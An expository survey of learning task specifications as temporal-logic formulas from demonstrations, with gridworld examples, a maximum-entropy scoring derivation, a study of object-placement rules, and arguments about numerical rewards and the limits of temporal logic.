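# Limits of learning intentions as logical formulas: expressiveness, cost and errors

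## Inferring an intention as a logical formula

Specification inference from demonstrations takes recordings of someone carrying out a task and infers a logical formula that describes what the person was trying to do. The formula is usually written in temporal logic, a family of languages for statements about what happens over time, such as "the robot never touches lava". Roboticists care about this because showing a machine a task is often easier than programming it. Planning software can then search for behaviour that satisfies the formula, and an engineer can read the formula or combine it with other requirements.

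The problem is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives recorded behaviour, assumes that the demonstrator was more or less maximising some reward, and looks for a reward function that explains the recordings. Traditionally, the reward of a whole run is the sum of the rewards of its states. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every possible run optimal. The learner therefore needs a further principle for choosing, and a common one is to pick the reward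 function that most probably lay behind the runs. Specification inference applies the same principle to formulas instead of reward functions.

### States, traces and operators

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. A robot moves north, south, east or west over a grid of coloured tiles. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot must reach a yellow tile and never touch a red one. If it has stepped in water, it must also cross a brown tile before it charges.

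A *state* describes the situation at one moment (the robot is in row three, column five), and an *action* is a choice available in that state (move north). The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *proposition* is a yes-or-no feature of a state, such as "on a red tile", or "red" for short. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of states and actions, and its *trace* records only which propositions were true at each moment. If a robot starts on an uncoloured tile, wades, dries off and charges, the trace is plain, blue, brown, yellow.

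Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ⇒ for "if ... then") and with operators that refer to other instants. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four common operators for the future, and its past-time counterpart has four for the past.

| Operator | Condition at a given instant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next, X a | a holds at the following instant | X yellow: the robot will be on a charger one step from now |
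| eventually, F a | a holds now or later | F yellow: the robot will reach a charger |
| always, G a | a holds now and at every later instant | G ¬red: the robot will stay off lava |
| until, a U b | b holds now or later, and a holds at every instant before that | ¬yellow U brown: the robot stays off chargers until it reaches a drying tile |
| previously, ⊖ a | there was an instant just before this one, and a held at it | ⊖ blue: the robot was in water one step ago |
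| once, O a | a holds now or held earlier | O blue: the robot has been in water |
| historically, H a | a holds now and held at every earlier instant | H ¬red: the robot has never touched lava |
| since, a S b | b holds now or held earlier, and a has held at every instant after that | ¬blue S brown: the robot has crossed a drying tile and has stayed out of water afterwards |

De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, evaluate a forward-looking formula at the first instant of the trace and a past-time formula at the last. Because demonstrations end, "always" means "up to the last instant". On an endless trace, "always eventually yellow" requires infinitely many visits to yellow, but on a finite trace it requires only that the trace finish on yellow, as De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear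 Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

Past-time operators suit rewards because a reward normally depends on what has already happened. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) used them this way long before anyone tried to learn such formulas from demonstrations. In one of its examples, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it, which can be written as delivered ∧ O requested.

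A *specification* is a rule that every trace either satisfies or violates, so we can define it as the set of traces that satisfy it. Equivalently, it is a reward function that assigns 1 to traces in that set and 0 to all others, and that depends on the whole trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Jha's group use both definitions, for traces of a fixed length.

### The robot's two requirements, worked by hand

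The first requirement, to charge and avoid lava, is

H ¬red ∧ O yellow

and the second, the drying rule, is

H((yellow ∧ O blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

In words, whenever the robot is on a charger and has at some point been in water, it must have crossed a drying tile and stayed out of water since. The table shows two traces with the same four tiles in different orders. Both contain yellow and neither contains red, so both satisfy the first requirement. The second requirement is evaluated at each instant, and the last column gives the value of the part of the formula inside the outer H.

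| Trace | Instant | Tile | O blue | ¬blue S brown | (yellow ∧ O blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | plain | no | no | yes |
| A | 2 | blue | yes | no | yes |
| A | 3 | brown | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 4 | yellow | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1 | plain | no | no | yes |
| B | 2 | brown | no | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | blue | yes | no | yes |
| B | 4 | yellow | yes | no | **no** |

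The "if" part is false at most instants, because the robot is not on a charger, so the implication holds by default. Trace A passes at all four instants, so it satisfies the drying rule. Trace B fails at the fourth, because the robot dried itself before it got wet. Nothing the robot does afterwards can repair this, because the operator H would still cover the fourth instant even if the robot went on to a brown tile and charged again.

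The pair also shows why a simple reward cannot express the rule. Such a reward gives each colour a fixed number and adds up the numbers along the trace, without discounting later steps. A and B receive the same total whatever the numbers are, even though one robot obeyed the rule and the other broke it.

Different formulas can express the same specification. If no tile has two colours, the drying rule accepts exactly the same traces as H((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow), which means that if the robot has been in water and has not crossed a drying tile since, it is not on a charger. The two formulas differ in *formula size*, the number of nodes in the syntax tree. The original has ten nodes and this one has eight. Both are also quite literal, as is "O yellow", which is true if the robot has touched a charger at some instant, even if it rolled over the charger without stopping.

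### How an automaton supplies the memory

One can check the drying rule without keeping a full record of the run. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove relied on the fact that one can update each past-time operator from what holds now and what held an instant earlier. For "since", a S b holds now if b holds now, or if a holds now and a S b held at the previous instant. In the shorter version of the drying rule, ¬brown S blue means "the robot is wet". The robot is wet now if it stands on blue, or if it was wet a moment ago and does not stand on brown. Tracking this takes one bit, and the outer H takes another, for whether the robot has ever charged while wet. These are the two bits of history that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Jha's group count for this task.

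An *automaton* is a finite machine whose state records such bits. It starts in one state, reads the trace one instant at a time, changes state according to a fixed table, and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. Five states are enough for both requirements: dry and not yet charged, wet and not yet charged, dry and charged, wet and charged, and failed. Stepping on red in any state, or charging while wet, leads to "failed", which the automaton never leaves. The accepting states are "dry and charged" and "wet and charged". De Giacomo and colleagues show that every past-time formula has an equivalent automaton, though its number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

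Once the automaton exists, ordinary planning methods work again. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches rewards to an automaton and lets the agent choose its actions based on the current pair of environment state and automaton state. The same move onto the same tile can then earn different rewards, depending on the automaton's state. A reward that depended on the environment's history now depends only on the current pair. On an 8 by 8 grid, the robot's five automaton states give only 320 pairs.

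A designer who already knows the rule can add a "wet" flag by hand. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia observe, a learner can't do this because which parts of the history matter depends on the goal, which it has yet to infer. It therefore has to learn what to remember along with the goal.

### The inference problem

The problem has three ingredients in the formulation of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues: the dynamics M, the demonstrations X, and a *candidate class* Φ, the set of formulas that the learner may consider. The answer is the candidate with the highest probability given the rest:

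φ* = arg max over φ in Φ of Pr(φ | M, X).

By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ). The first factor is the probability that someone who intended φ would have produced these runs, and the second is how plausible φ was before seeing them. Computing the first factor requires a model of how a person with a given intention behaves. In the 2017 model, roughly, a candidate formula scores higher when the demonstrations satisfy it more often than random actions would.

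The learner needs to know the dynamics to tell choices from accidents. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of the robot task, in which wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 at each step. The robot tries to move left, slips into the water, detours to a brown tile and then heads down. The recording ends before the robot charges. If the robot wanted only to charge and avoid lava, the detour would make no sense, because a more direct path was open. Under the drying rule, the detour is expected. The slip gives almost no information about the robot's intention, because the robot did not choose it.

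A demonstration gives the learner less information than a labelled example of success, because nobody tells the learner whether a run succeeded, and some runs fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show a robot that wind prevents from completing its task. A person looking at the moves it attempted can still guess that it was trying to reach the yellow tile and avoid the red ones.

In the original experiment, the robot already had the first requirement and had to learn the second from five demonstrations. The candidate class contained 930 specifications, each joining the known requirement to one formula from a small grammar over the four colours. The search returned the drying rule exactly, but the task was easier because the experimenters had supplied half of the intention and all of the relevant propositions, and their grammar could express the missing rule.

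### "Logical intentions" and the limits its authors concede

The phrase comes from the subtitle of *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality: Beyond Numerical Rewards to Logical Intentions* (Jha and Rushby, 2019), a paper for a symposium on conscious AI systems. Jha and Rushby start from the conjecture that consciousness serves shared intentionality, the human ability to work in teams with common goals and plans. To share a plan, one person has to compress it into a short description that another can unpack, and they use a logical formula to stand in for that description. The inference method does not depend on the conjecture. Both the method and the charging robot come from the 2017 paper, which Jha co-authored. Jha and Rushby present both requirements as a single inferred formula, with the same running time and number of candidates examined as in the earlier experiment, where the learner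 had started with the first half.

They acknowledge that their approach covers only behaviour representable as a time trace and only intentions that temporal logic can express. They give proving theorems and writing a mystery novel as examples of tasks that do not fit easily, and they suggest that a learner would need some hierarchy in which it builds new intentions from ones it has already inferred.

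The theorem example can be written as the formula F proved, where the single proposition "proved" is true once a valid proof is on the page. This formula is correct but contains almost no information. It doesn't describe how a mathematician works towards a proof, and all the difficulty lies in the program that decides whether "proved" is true. For the novel, it is hard to say what the propositions would be, and a richer or weaker language would still have to start from some list of them.

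### Where error can enter

One source of error is the language, meaning the propositions together with the candidate class. Suppose the robot's sensors cannot distinguish brown tiles from plain ones. Trace A then becomes plain, blue, plain, yellow, and trace B becomes plain, plain, blue, yellow. No formula over the remaining colours can express the drying rule, but the learner will still return the highest-scoring candidate, even though the correct rule is not among the candidates.

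The inference can go wrong even when the language is adequate. Jha and Rushby consider a learner that sees only runs that never touch blue or brown. It infers H ¬red ∧ O yellow, which is reasonable given the evidence but captures only half of what the demonstrator meant. The learner can also end up with the wrong formula if the demonstrations contain mistakes, the model of the dynamics is wrong, or the search stops too early.

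The remaining source of error is how the learned formula is used. A robot that has learned only to charge and avoid lava, and that plans the shortest route, will drive through water and straight onto the charger whenever that route is shortest, and the run will fully satisfy its formula. If the learner passes on only the most probable formula, the planner also gets no information about alternatives, such as a formula with the drying rule that may have been almost as probable.

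## The case for formulas as the form of a learned intention

Despite these sources of error, several researchers argue that a machine should learn a formula rather than a numerical reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argued this in 2017, and Kasenberg and Scheutz, who were concerned with teaching machines ethical behaviour, reached a similar view in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Between them, they claim that a formula can express order and memory, that it combines cleanly with other formulas, that people can read it, and that existing planning and verification software can use it.

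### What a formula offers a learner

A learner that does not yet know which parts of the history matter could store all of it in the state, but a robot with four possible moves can make over a million different sequences of ten moves, and each further move multiplies the number by four. Researchers call this the curse of history. Comparing formulas can avoid it, because each candidate formula comes with its own automaton, which may need only a few bits of memory.

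The argument about combination starts by defining a specification as a function that returns 1 or 0 for a whole run. For two specifications A and B, "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, "A or B" is the larger, and "if A then B" is the larger of 1 − A and B. An agent that maximises "A and B" gets nothing for completing only one task, so it has to attempt both. Adding two learned rewards gives no such guarantee, because the result depends on the scale of each reward and on how steeply the agent discounts the future. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that more careful ways of combining rewards already existed, but those methods handled only "and" or only "or". They also limited how far the combined behaviour fell short of the optimum without ruling out a step into lava.

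Kasenberg and Scheutz raise the concern that human instructors may find a reward function hard to understand and correct. Their learner looks for short formulas that fit the demonstrations better than they fit random behaviour. It measures fit by how many time steps must be deleted from a run for the formula to hold, and it counts earlier deletions more heavily. One of their examples is a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery in a dirty room. In all 20 repetitions, the search returned G roomClean, "the room is always clean". Since the room starts out dirty, this means keeping it clean for as much of the time as possible. The search never returned the longer formula that had generated the demonstrations, but Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the short one describes the behaviour better, because it leads to identical runs. An instructor who knows the notation can see what the learner has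 concluded and object to it. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could easily recover the goal in both of their test problems, and probably faster.

Given a formula and a model of the world, existing planners can also compute the policy (the rule for choosing actions) most likely to satisfy the formula. Similar software can check in advance whether any behaviour satisfies two requirements at once. Adding rewards together would hide such a conflict, because an agent can always maximise the sum, even if the two tasks are incompatible. Jha and Rushby emphasise this kind of reasoning most. They want an agent to analyse its own understanding of a goal and to coordinate several goals, and in their view a numerical reward lacks the logical structure needed for either.

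Most of this is an argument against rewards that add up numbers for individual states, and much less against a reward attached to an automaton, which also has memory. A specification is itself a reward with only two values and a logical structure, so the disagreement is over whether a learner should use only rewards of that kind.

### A learned reward that leads the robot into lava

The best-known example in the 2017 paper shows what happens when the world changes after learning. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from the grid, so the task was only to reach a charger without touching lava. They then learned a reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that matches the averages seen in the demonstrations and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the behaviour. The learner had three yes-or-no features: lava, charger and "is wet".

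To act on the learned reward, the robot needs a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the further in the future they lie. With a factor of 0.69, the robot avoided the lava and reached a charger. The researchers then deleted the charging tile in the top left corner without changing the reward or the discount factor. A lava-free route to another charger still existed, but a path through the lava now had the highest discounted sum of rewards.

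An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose reaching a charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, touching lava gives a reward of −2, and the robot multiplies the reward from its k-th move by the discount factor to the power k. Charger A is five moves away on a clear route. Charger B is four moves away if the robot crosses one lava tile on its second move, and ten moves away if it goes around.

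| Route | Total at discount 0.69 | Total at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| to A, clear | 1.56 | 9.51 |
| to B, across the lava | 1.31 | 7.65 |
| to B, around the lava | 0.24 | 9.04 |

As long as A exists, the robot goes there and looks safe. Without A, at a discount of 0.69, crossing the lava scores much higher than taking the detour. The robot's "avoid lava" was only a penalty, and nothing in the first world outweighed it.

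The formula H ¬red ∧ O yellow gives 0 to every run that touches lava, however short the run, so a planner that maximises it takes the detour if the time limit allows. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia observe that an abstract task such as "avoid lava" picks out a different set of runs when the map changes. The task keeps its meaning without anyone adjusting a number.

The table also shows an easy repair, since a discount of 0.99 gives safe behaviour in both worlds. A heavier penalty for lava would work too. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that other discount factors would avoid the failure, but reply that somebody would then have to supervise the choice, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. This is fair, but 0.69 is a steep discount (it halves the value of a reward in less than two moves), and they give no reason for choosing it. The example shows that a learned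 reward can fail in this way, but not how often. The comparison is also uneven, because the reward was learned from demonstrations, whereas in the paper's next experiment the experimenters wrote the formula for charging and avoiding lava by hand.

### Deriving the maximum-entropy score

The 2017 paper uses the same maximum entropy principle to measure how well a candidate formula φ explains the demonstrations. Let n be the number of demonstrations and k the number that satisfy φ. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies φ, and q the chance rate, which is the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy φ.

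Many distributions over runs are consistent with a demonstrator who satisfies φ with probability p. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits to nothing beyond p and the dynamics. It has the form

Pr(run | φ) = w(run) · exp(λ · φ(run)) / Z,

where w(run) is the product of the transition probabilities along the run, φ(run) is 1 or 0, and λ and Z are constants that make the probabilities come out right. Because φ(run) has only two possible values, the exponential does too. Compared with random behaviour, the model therefore multiplies the probability of every satisfying run by one common factor and that of every violating run by another.

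The two factors follow from the totals. Under random actions, the satisfying runs have total probability q, and under the model they must have total probability p, so their factor is p/q. By the same reasoning, the factor for violating runs is (1 − p)/(1 − q). Hence

Pr(run | φ) = Pr(run | random actions) · p/q, if the run satisfies φ,

Pr(run | φ) = Pr(run | random actions) · (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not.

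For n independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln Pr(X | φ) = ln Pr(X | random actions) + k · ln(p/q) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison. The learner does not know p, but it can estimate it by the success rate k/n. Substituting k = np and n − k = n(1 − p) turns the remaining terms into

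n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. In general, the KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of ln(P(outcome)/Q(outcome)). It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

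Take five demonstrations, four of which satisfy a formula with a chance rate of 0.1. Then p = 0.8, and the divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.664 − 0.301 = 1.363.

Multiplying this by five gives a score of 6.81. Since e^6.81 is about 910, the five demonstrations are about 910 times as probable under the model as under random actions.

One problem remains. Replacing a formula by its negation changes p to 1 − p and q to 1 − q, which leaves the divergence unchanged. "Avoid lava" and "touch lava" would always tie. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, so the score becomes

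score(φ) = n · KL(p‖q) if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the score for some hypothetical candidates and five demonstrations.

| Demonstrations satisfied | Chance rate | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 (the formula "true") | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.47 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 11.51 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 1.363 | 6.81 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.01 | 3.186 | 15.93 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.9 | 1.363 | 0 (worse than chance) |

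A formula that every run satisfies scores zero because it explains nothing. The method tolerates some failed demonstrations, since a formula that one of the five demonstrations violates can still outscore one that all five satisfy, if random actions would hardly ever satisfy the first formula.

The derivation is sound if the world has no chance events or the demonstrator fixes all the actions in advance. If there is wind, the factor p/q applies to whole runs, including the wind's effect on them, so the modelled demonstrator is too optimistic and acts as if it could count on favourable gusts. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's 2019 correction, which matters most when a demonstration fails, uses a causal version of the principle, in which each action depends only on what has happened so far.

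### Why the strictest formula wins, and how the search uses this

Suppose that one formula implies another, as H ¬red ∧ O yellow implies O yellow. Every run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one, so the stricter formula cannot have the higher chance rate. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, they also have the same p, and only q can separate their scores. The derivative of the divergence with respect to q is

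(q − p) / (q · (1 − q)),

which is negative as long as q is below p. Lowering the chance rate therefore raises the score. Among nested formulas that the same demonstrations satisfy, the strictest has the highest score, because satisfying it by luck is hardest.

The strictest description of five demonstrations is "the robot makes one of exactly these five runs". If the candidate class contained a formula for this description, no formula that all five runs satisfy could score higher. The score doesn't penalise such a formula, because the 2017 model treats all candidates as equally plausible beforehand, so the grammar that generates the candidates has to exclude it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia regard good prior probabilities as essential for avoiding this kind of overfitting. Kasenberg and Scheutz address it by minimising formula size as a separate objective, and in their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte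 and colleagues add the length of the task's description to the quantity their search minimises.

The search in the 2017 paper turns the preference for strictness into a saving. Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is cheap, whereas computing a chance rate is expensive, so the aim is to compute as few chance rates as possible. The algorithm arranges the candidates in a diagram, with an arrow from one formula to another when the first is known to imply the second. At the bottom is "false", which no run satisfies, and at the top is "true". The search begins at the bottom and works upwards, and it handles each formula as follows:

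1. Count the demonstrations that satisfy the formula.
2. Compare this count with the counts of the stricter formulas directly below it.
3. If one of them has the same count, skip the formula. The same demonstrations must satisfy both, so the looser one cannot score higher.
4. Otherwise, compute the chance rate and the score, and keep the formula if it beats the best so far.

Suppose the candidates are "false", H ¬red ∧ O yellow, O yellow and "true", in that order, and five demonstrations all reach a charger without touching lava. The number of demonstrations that satisfy the candidate rises from zero to five at the second candidate, so the algorithm computes that candidate's chance rate. The number stays at five for the last two, so the algorithm skips them. Five demonstrations allow only six different counts, so a single chain of candidates like this one needs at most six chance rates, even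 if it contains thousands of formulas. The saving is smaller for real candidate classes because they contain many formulas that do not imply one another.

### The gridworld experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on the earlier task, in which the charging robot had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. The grammar for the missing rule allowed "historically" or "once" in front of either a simple condition or an "if ... then" between two simple conditions. A simple condition was a colour or its negation, or two of these joined by "and" or "since". The 930 candidates left after removing trivially false formulas included some odd rules, such as H(red ⇒ (¬brown S blue)), under which the robot must be wet before it enters lava.

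The search recovered the drying rule in about 95 seconds and computed 172 chance rates, about 18% of the number a brute-force search would have needed. The 95 seconds appear to exclude the time spent building the diagram of implications, which the search takes as an input. A program for solving logical constraints determined the diagram's arrows, and an engineer can reuse the diagram in any world with the same propositions. Jha and Rushby note that some demonstrations also suggested wrong intentions, such as that the robot should get wet and dry itself before every charge.

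The researchers also report that some achievable behaviour satisfies both the old and new requirements, so an agent that optimises the combined formula must do both tasks. They extend this to the changed world in which the learned reward failed. That conclusion follows from the meaning of "and", not from a trial comparing robots with learned formulas and robots with learned rewards on the same altered grids.

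The experiment is weak evidence because it used only one grid, one hidden rule and one set of demonstrations. Nobody varied the number of demonstrations or ran another learner on the same problem. The result shows that the score and the search work together on a problem that suits them.

In 2019, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, from the same group, used the same task to score eight hand-picked specifications against six demonstrations, one of which had failed because the robot kept slipping. They used the causal version of the model and compared each specification with "true". The full task ranked first, with a log-likelihood 27 above that of "true". Charging and staying dry, without the lava rule, ranked second at 15 above, while "avoid lava" on its own scored 22 below. A rule can thus look like a bad explanation in isolation and still belong to the best one, which is a reason to compare combinations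 rather than collect individually plausible rules.

The 2021 paper partly answers the objection that the experimenters had supplied half of the intention. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave their program two complete demonstrations, a direct trip to the charger and a finished version of the run with the slip into water, and let it consider any automaton over the four colours. The most probable automaton it found contained the drying rule and treated lava as a permanent failure, although nobody had told the program about either. It differed from the intended automaton on some continuations that were indistinguishable given the demonstrations and the 15-step planning horizon. The researchers had also removed plain tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours, which made automata that count steps less likely. The output was an automaton, so a person would have had to read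 a state diagram instead of a formula.

### Inferring people's rules for placing objects

Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, asked 35 people whether a formula inferred from a person's behaviour captures what that person had in mind, a question the gridworld papers do not address. Their formulas are spatial rather than temporal, and each describes how classes of rectangular objects lie relative to one another, for example "every blue object is north of every red object" or "every red object touches another red object". The language, called PARCC, combines such statements with "and", "or" and "not".

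The inference uses the 2017 paper's comparison with chance. The program first collects the rules that hold in all of a person's arrangements, including rules with alternatives joined by "or". For each rule, it then uses 100 arrangements made without that rule in mind to estimate the probability that the person's arrangements would satisfy it by accident. If this probability is below 0.05, the program counts the rule as intended. It joins all the intended rules with "and".

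Each participant worked with an on-screen table that held an open box and had to place two to four objects in each of three colours. The procedure had five steps:

1. The participant made five arrangements without any instruction about patterns.
2. The researchers showed the participant eight prepared arrangements, all of which satisfied the same 12 formulas.
3. The participant made eight new arrangements that followed whatever patterns he or she had noticed.
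4. The participant described those patterns in ordinary language. After an introduction to PARCC, the participant also wrote them as a PARCC specification.
5. A program generated one arrangement from the inferred specification and one from the written specification, and the participant rated how well each matched his or her own patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants rated the arrangement from the inferred specification significantly above the midpoint of 3 (p = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸) and the one from their own written specification significantly below it (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷). Cuellar and colleagues also counted how many participants' specifications contained each of the 12 formulas behind the prepared arrangements. The table groups these formulas by type.

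| Type of rule | Inferred from arrangements | Written in PARCC | Described in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| order of the colours, e.g. blue north of red | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| each object sits in a corner formed by other objects or walls | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
| objects of each colour lie inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

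The last row is the most telling, because almost nobody wrote that the objects belong in the box, although most people put them there. A program that follows a written specification without this rule can leave objects outside, which may partly explain why participants rated the results so poorly. The demonstrations supplied the missing rule, which is an advantage of inferring a formula over asking for one, at least with people new to the notation. Whether people can reliably read formulas is a separate question, but their trouble writing them gives some reason for doubt.

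The restrictions on the candidate formulas seem to have had little effect on the results. When Cuellar and colleagues relaxed the template that generates the candidates, the program checked nearly ten times as many formulas and inferred the same specification for each participant as before. The source of the comparison arrangements made no visible difference either. For 20 participants, a program placed the objects at random, and for the other 15, the researchers used the uninstructed arrangements of the first group. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.87), although samples of this size could miss a modest difference.

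There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The arrangement from the inferred specification always appeared on the left. Participants copied patterns that the researchers had generated from PARCC formulas, so the language was bound to suit those patterns. The researchers also acknowledge that matching participants' descriptions to formulas took some judgement.

The test for accidental rules is also lenient. The program treats each object as independent evidence and multiplies the probabilities. Three red objects in each of eight arrangements give 24 factors, so even a rule that 85% of randomly placed objects satisfy would pass, because 0.85 to the power 24 is about 0.02. But objects that touch each other are not independent. Cuellar and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is unrealistic and defend it by its results, but those results show how often the program recovered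 the 12 intended rules, not how many unintended ones it added.

Both arrangements that participants rated came from formulas. The study did not include a learned reward, so it supports using demonstrations to obtain a formula but does not show whether a reward learned from the same arrangements would have matched people's patterns equally well.

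## The case for numerical rewards and what temporal logic cannot express

Cuellar and colleagues asked their participants to rate arrangements on a scale from 1 to 5, although the formulas behind those arrangements can only be true or false. Many intentions, like those ratings, are a matter of degree. Someone who sends a robot for coffee wants it soon, hot and unspilled. They would accept a minute's delay to prevent a spill, but not an hour's, and might prefer a robot that always takes ten minutes to one that takes either two or sixteen. People who favour numerical rewards regard such intentions as typical.

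They can also appeal to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) applies it to whole runs. Suppose only finitely many runs are possible and someone can rank any two gambles over them. Suppose also that the ranking is transitive, that it treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never changes which is better. Then one can assign each run a number so that the better gamble always has the higher expected number. A formula is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1.

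With numerical rewards, a learner can also distinguish small mistakes from large ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model of an imperfect demonstrator, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β · expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimum. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. The 2017 model for formulas multiplies the probability of every run that violates the formula by the same factor, whether the robot stopped one tile short of the charger or drove the other way.

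The practical argument concerns training. Let U be a neural network that assigns a number to each run. If a person compares runs A and B, the same model with β = 1 gives the probability of preferring A as

Pr = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A))),

and the gradient of ln Pr with respect to the network's parameters is

(1 − Pr) · (∇U(A) − ∇U(B)).

The training program uses each comparison to adjust millions of parameters at once, and a comparison that the network already predicts with confidence changes them very little. Formulas can't be adjusted this way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search through candidate formulas instead, because the success rate and the chance rate have no well-defined gradient.

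Learning a reward also doesn't require anyone to define the relevant concepts beforehand. Subramani and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model that led a simulated agent to do backflips, without needing a proposition called "backflip". The approach suits tasks that are hard to write down but easy to judge.

### Counting steps

LTL cannot express some rules, even among those that are simply satisfied or violated. Suppose a robot must water a plant at every second step, starting with the first, and may do anything in between. An automaton for this rule needs two states, "must water now" and "free to choose", plus a failed state. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula expresses the rule.

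If p means "the robot waters the plant", the formula p ∧ G(p ⇒ XXp) is too strict. It requires watering at the first step and again two steps after any watering, so a robot that also waters at step 2 must water at step 4, which the rule leaves free.

The proof considers traces in which the robot waters at the first i steps, skips one step, and then waters for a fixed number of further steps. The rule allows the skip only at an even-numbered step, so its verdict alternates as i increases. A formula with n "next" operators, however, has the same value for every i above n:

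1. Deleting the first step of such a trace turns i into i − 1. A "next" operator evaluates the formula inside it on this shorter trace, so n of them can reduce i by at most n.
2. The formula a U b holds now if b holds now, or if a holds now and a U b holds at the following instant. Once a and b have constant values for large i, this either fixes the value of a U b or makes it the same at i as at i − 1.
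3. "Always" and "eventually" can be defined through "until", and "and", "or" and "not" cannot make constant values alternate.

Past-time operators do not help, because over finite traces they express the same rules as the future ones.

The theorem matters less for learning from demonstrations than it may seem. For runs of at most 15 steps, an engineer can write the rule as a list of eight requirements, for steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, though the list grows with the maximum run length and does not apply to runs beyond that maximum. Adding a proposition "odd step" gives the short formula G(odd ⇒ p). The linear dynamic logic of De Giacomo and Vardi can express any rule that a finite automaton can check. The 2021 learner that searches over automata is not subject to the limit.

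### Judging one run at a time

A more serious limit is that whether a run satisfies a specification cannot depend on any other run, because a specification is defined as a set of runs, or traces. Suppose a delivery robot must treat Ann and Ben alike. In one run Ann places an order and the robot takes the short corridor, and in another Ben places the same order and the robot takes the long one. Either run could have come from an impartial robot, so a formula that allows all impartial behaviour must accept both, even though together they show unequal treatment. A formula could require the short corridor for everyone, but that would also forbid a robot that takes the long one for everyone.

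The same limit applies to requirements about what the robot could have done. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They note that LTL makes assertions only about what in fact occurs. If a warehouse robot drives through a door and stays inside, its trace is the same whether or not the door locks behind it. Every LTL formula therefore has the same value in both cases, although the robot can return only if the door doesn't lock.

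Engineers have practical reasons for wanting requirements about which states a robot could reach, as well as which it does reach. If they train a robot in a simulator that underestimates some danger, the rule "never enter a state from which you could quickly reach an unsafe one" protects it better than "never enter an unsafe state". Research on avoiding side effects also involves requirements of this kind, because a robot that keeps many states reachable does less irreversible damage.

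Computation tree logic (CTL) can state many modal requirements because its operators range over possible continuations. The example is written AG EF start in CTL, which means that at every instant of every possible run, some continuation leads back to the start. However, a recording alone is no longer enough to determine whether the formula holds. A demonstrator who never went back may have kept the route open on purpose or by luck, and the learner has to work out from the dynamics which states allow a return.

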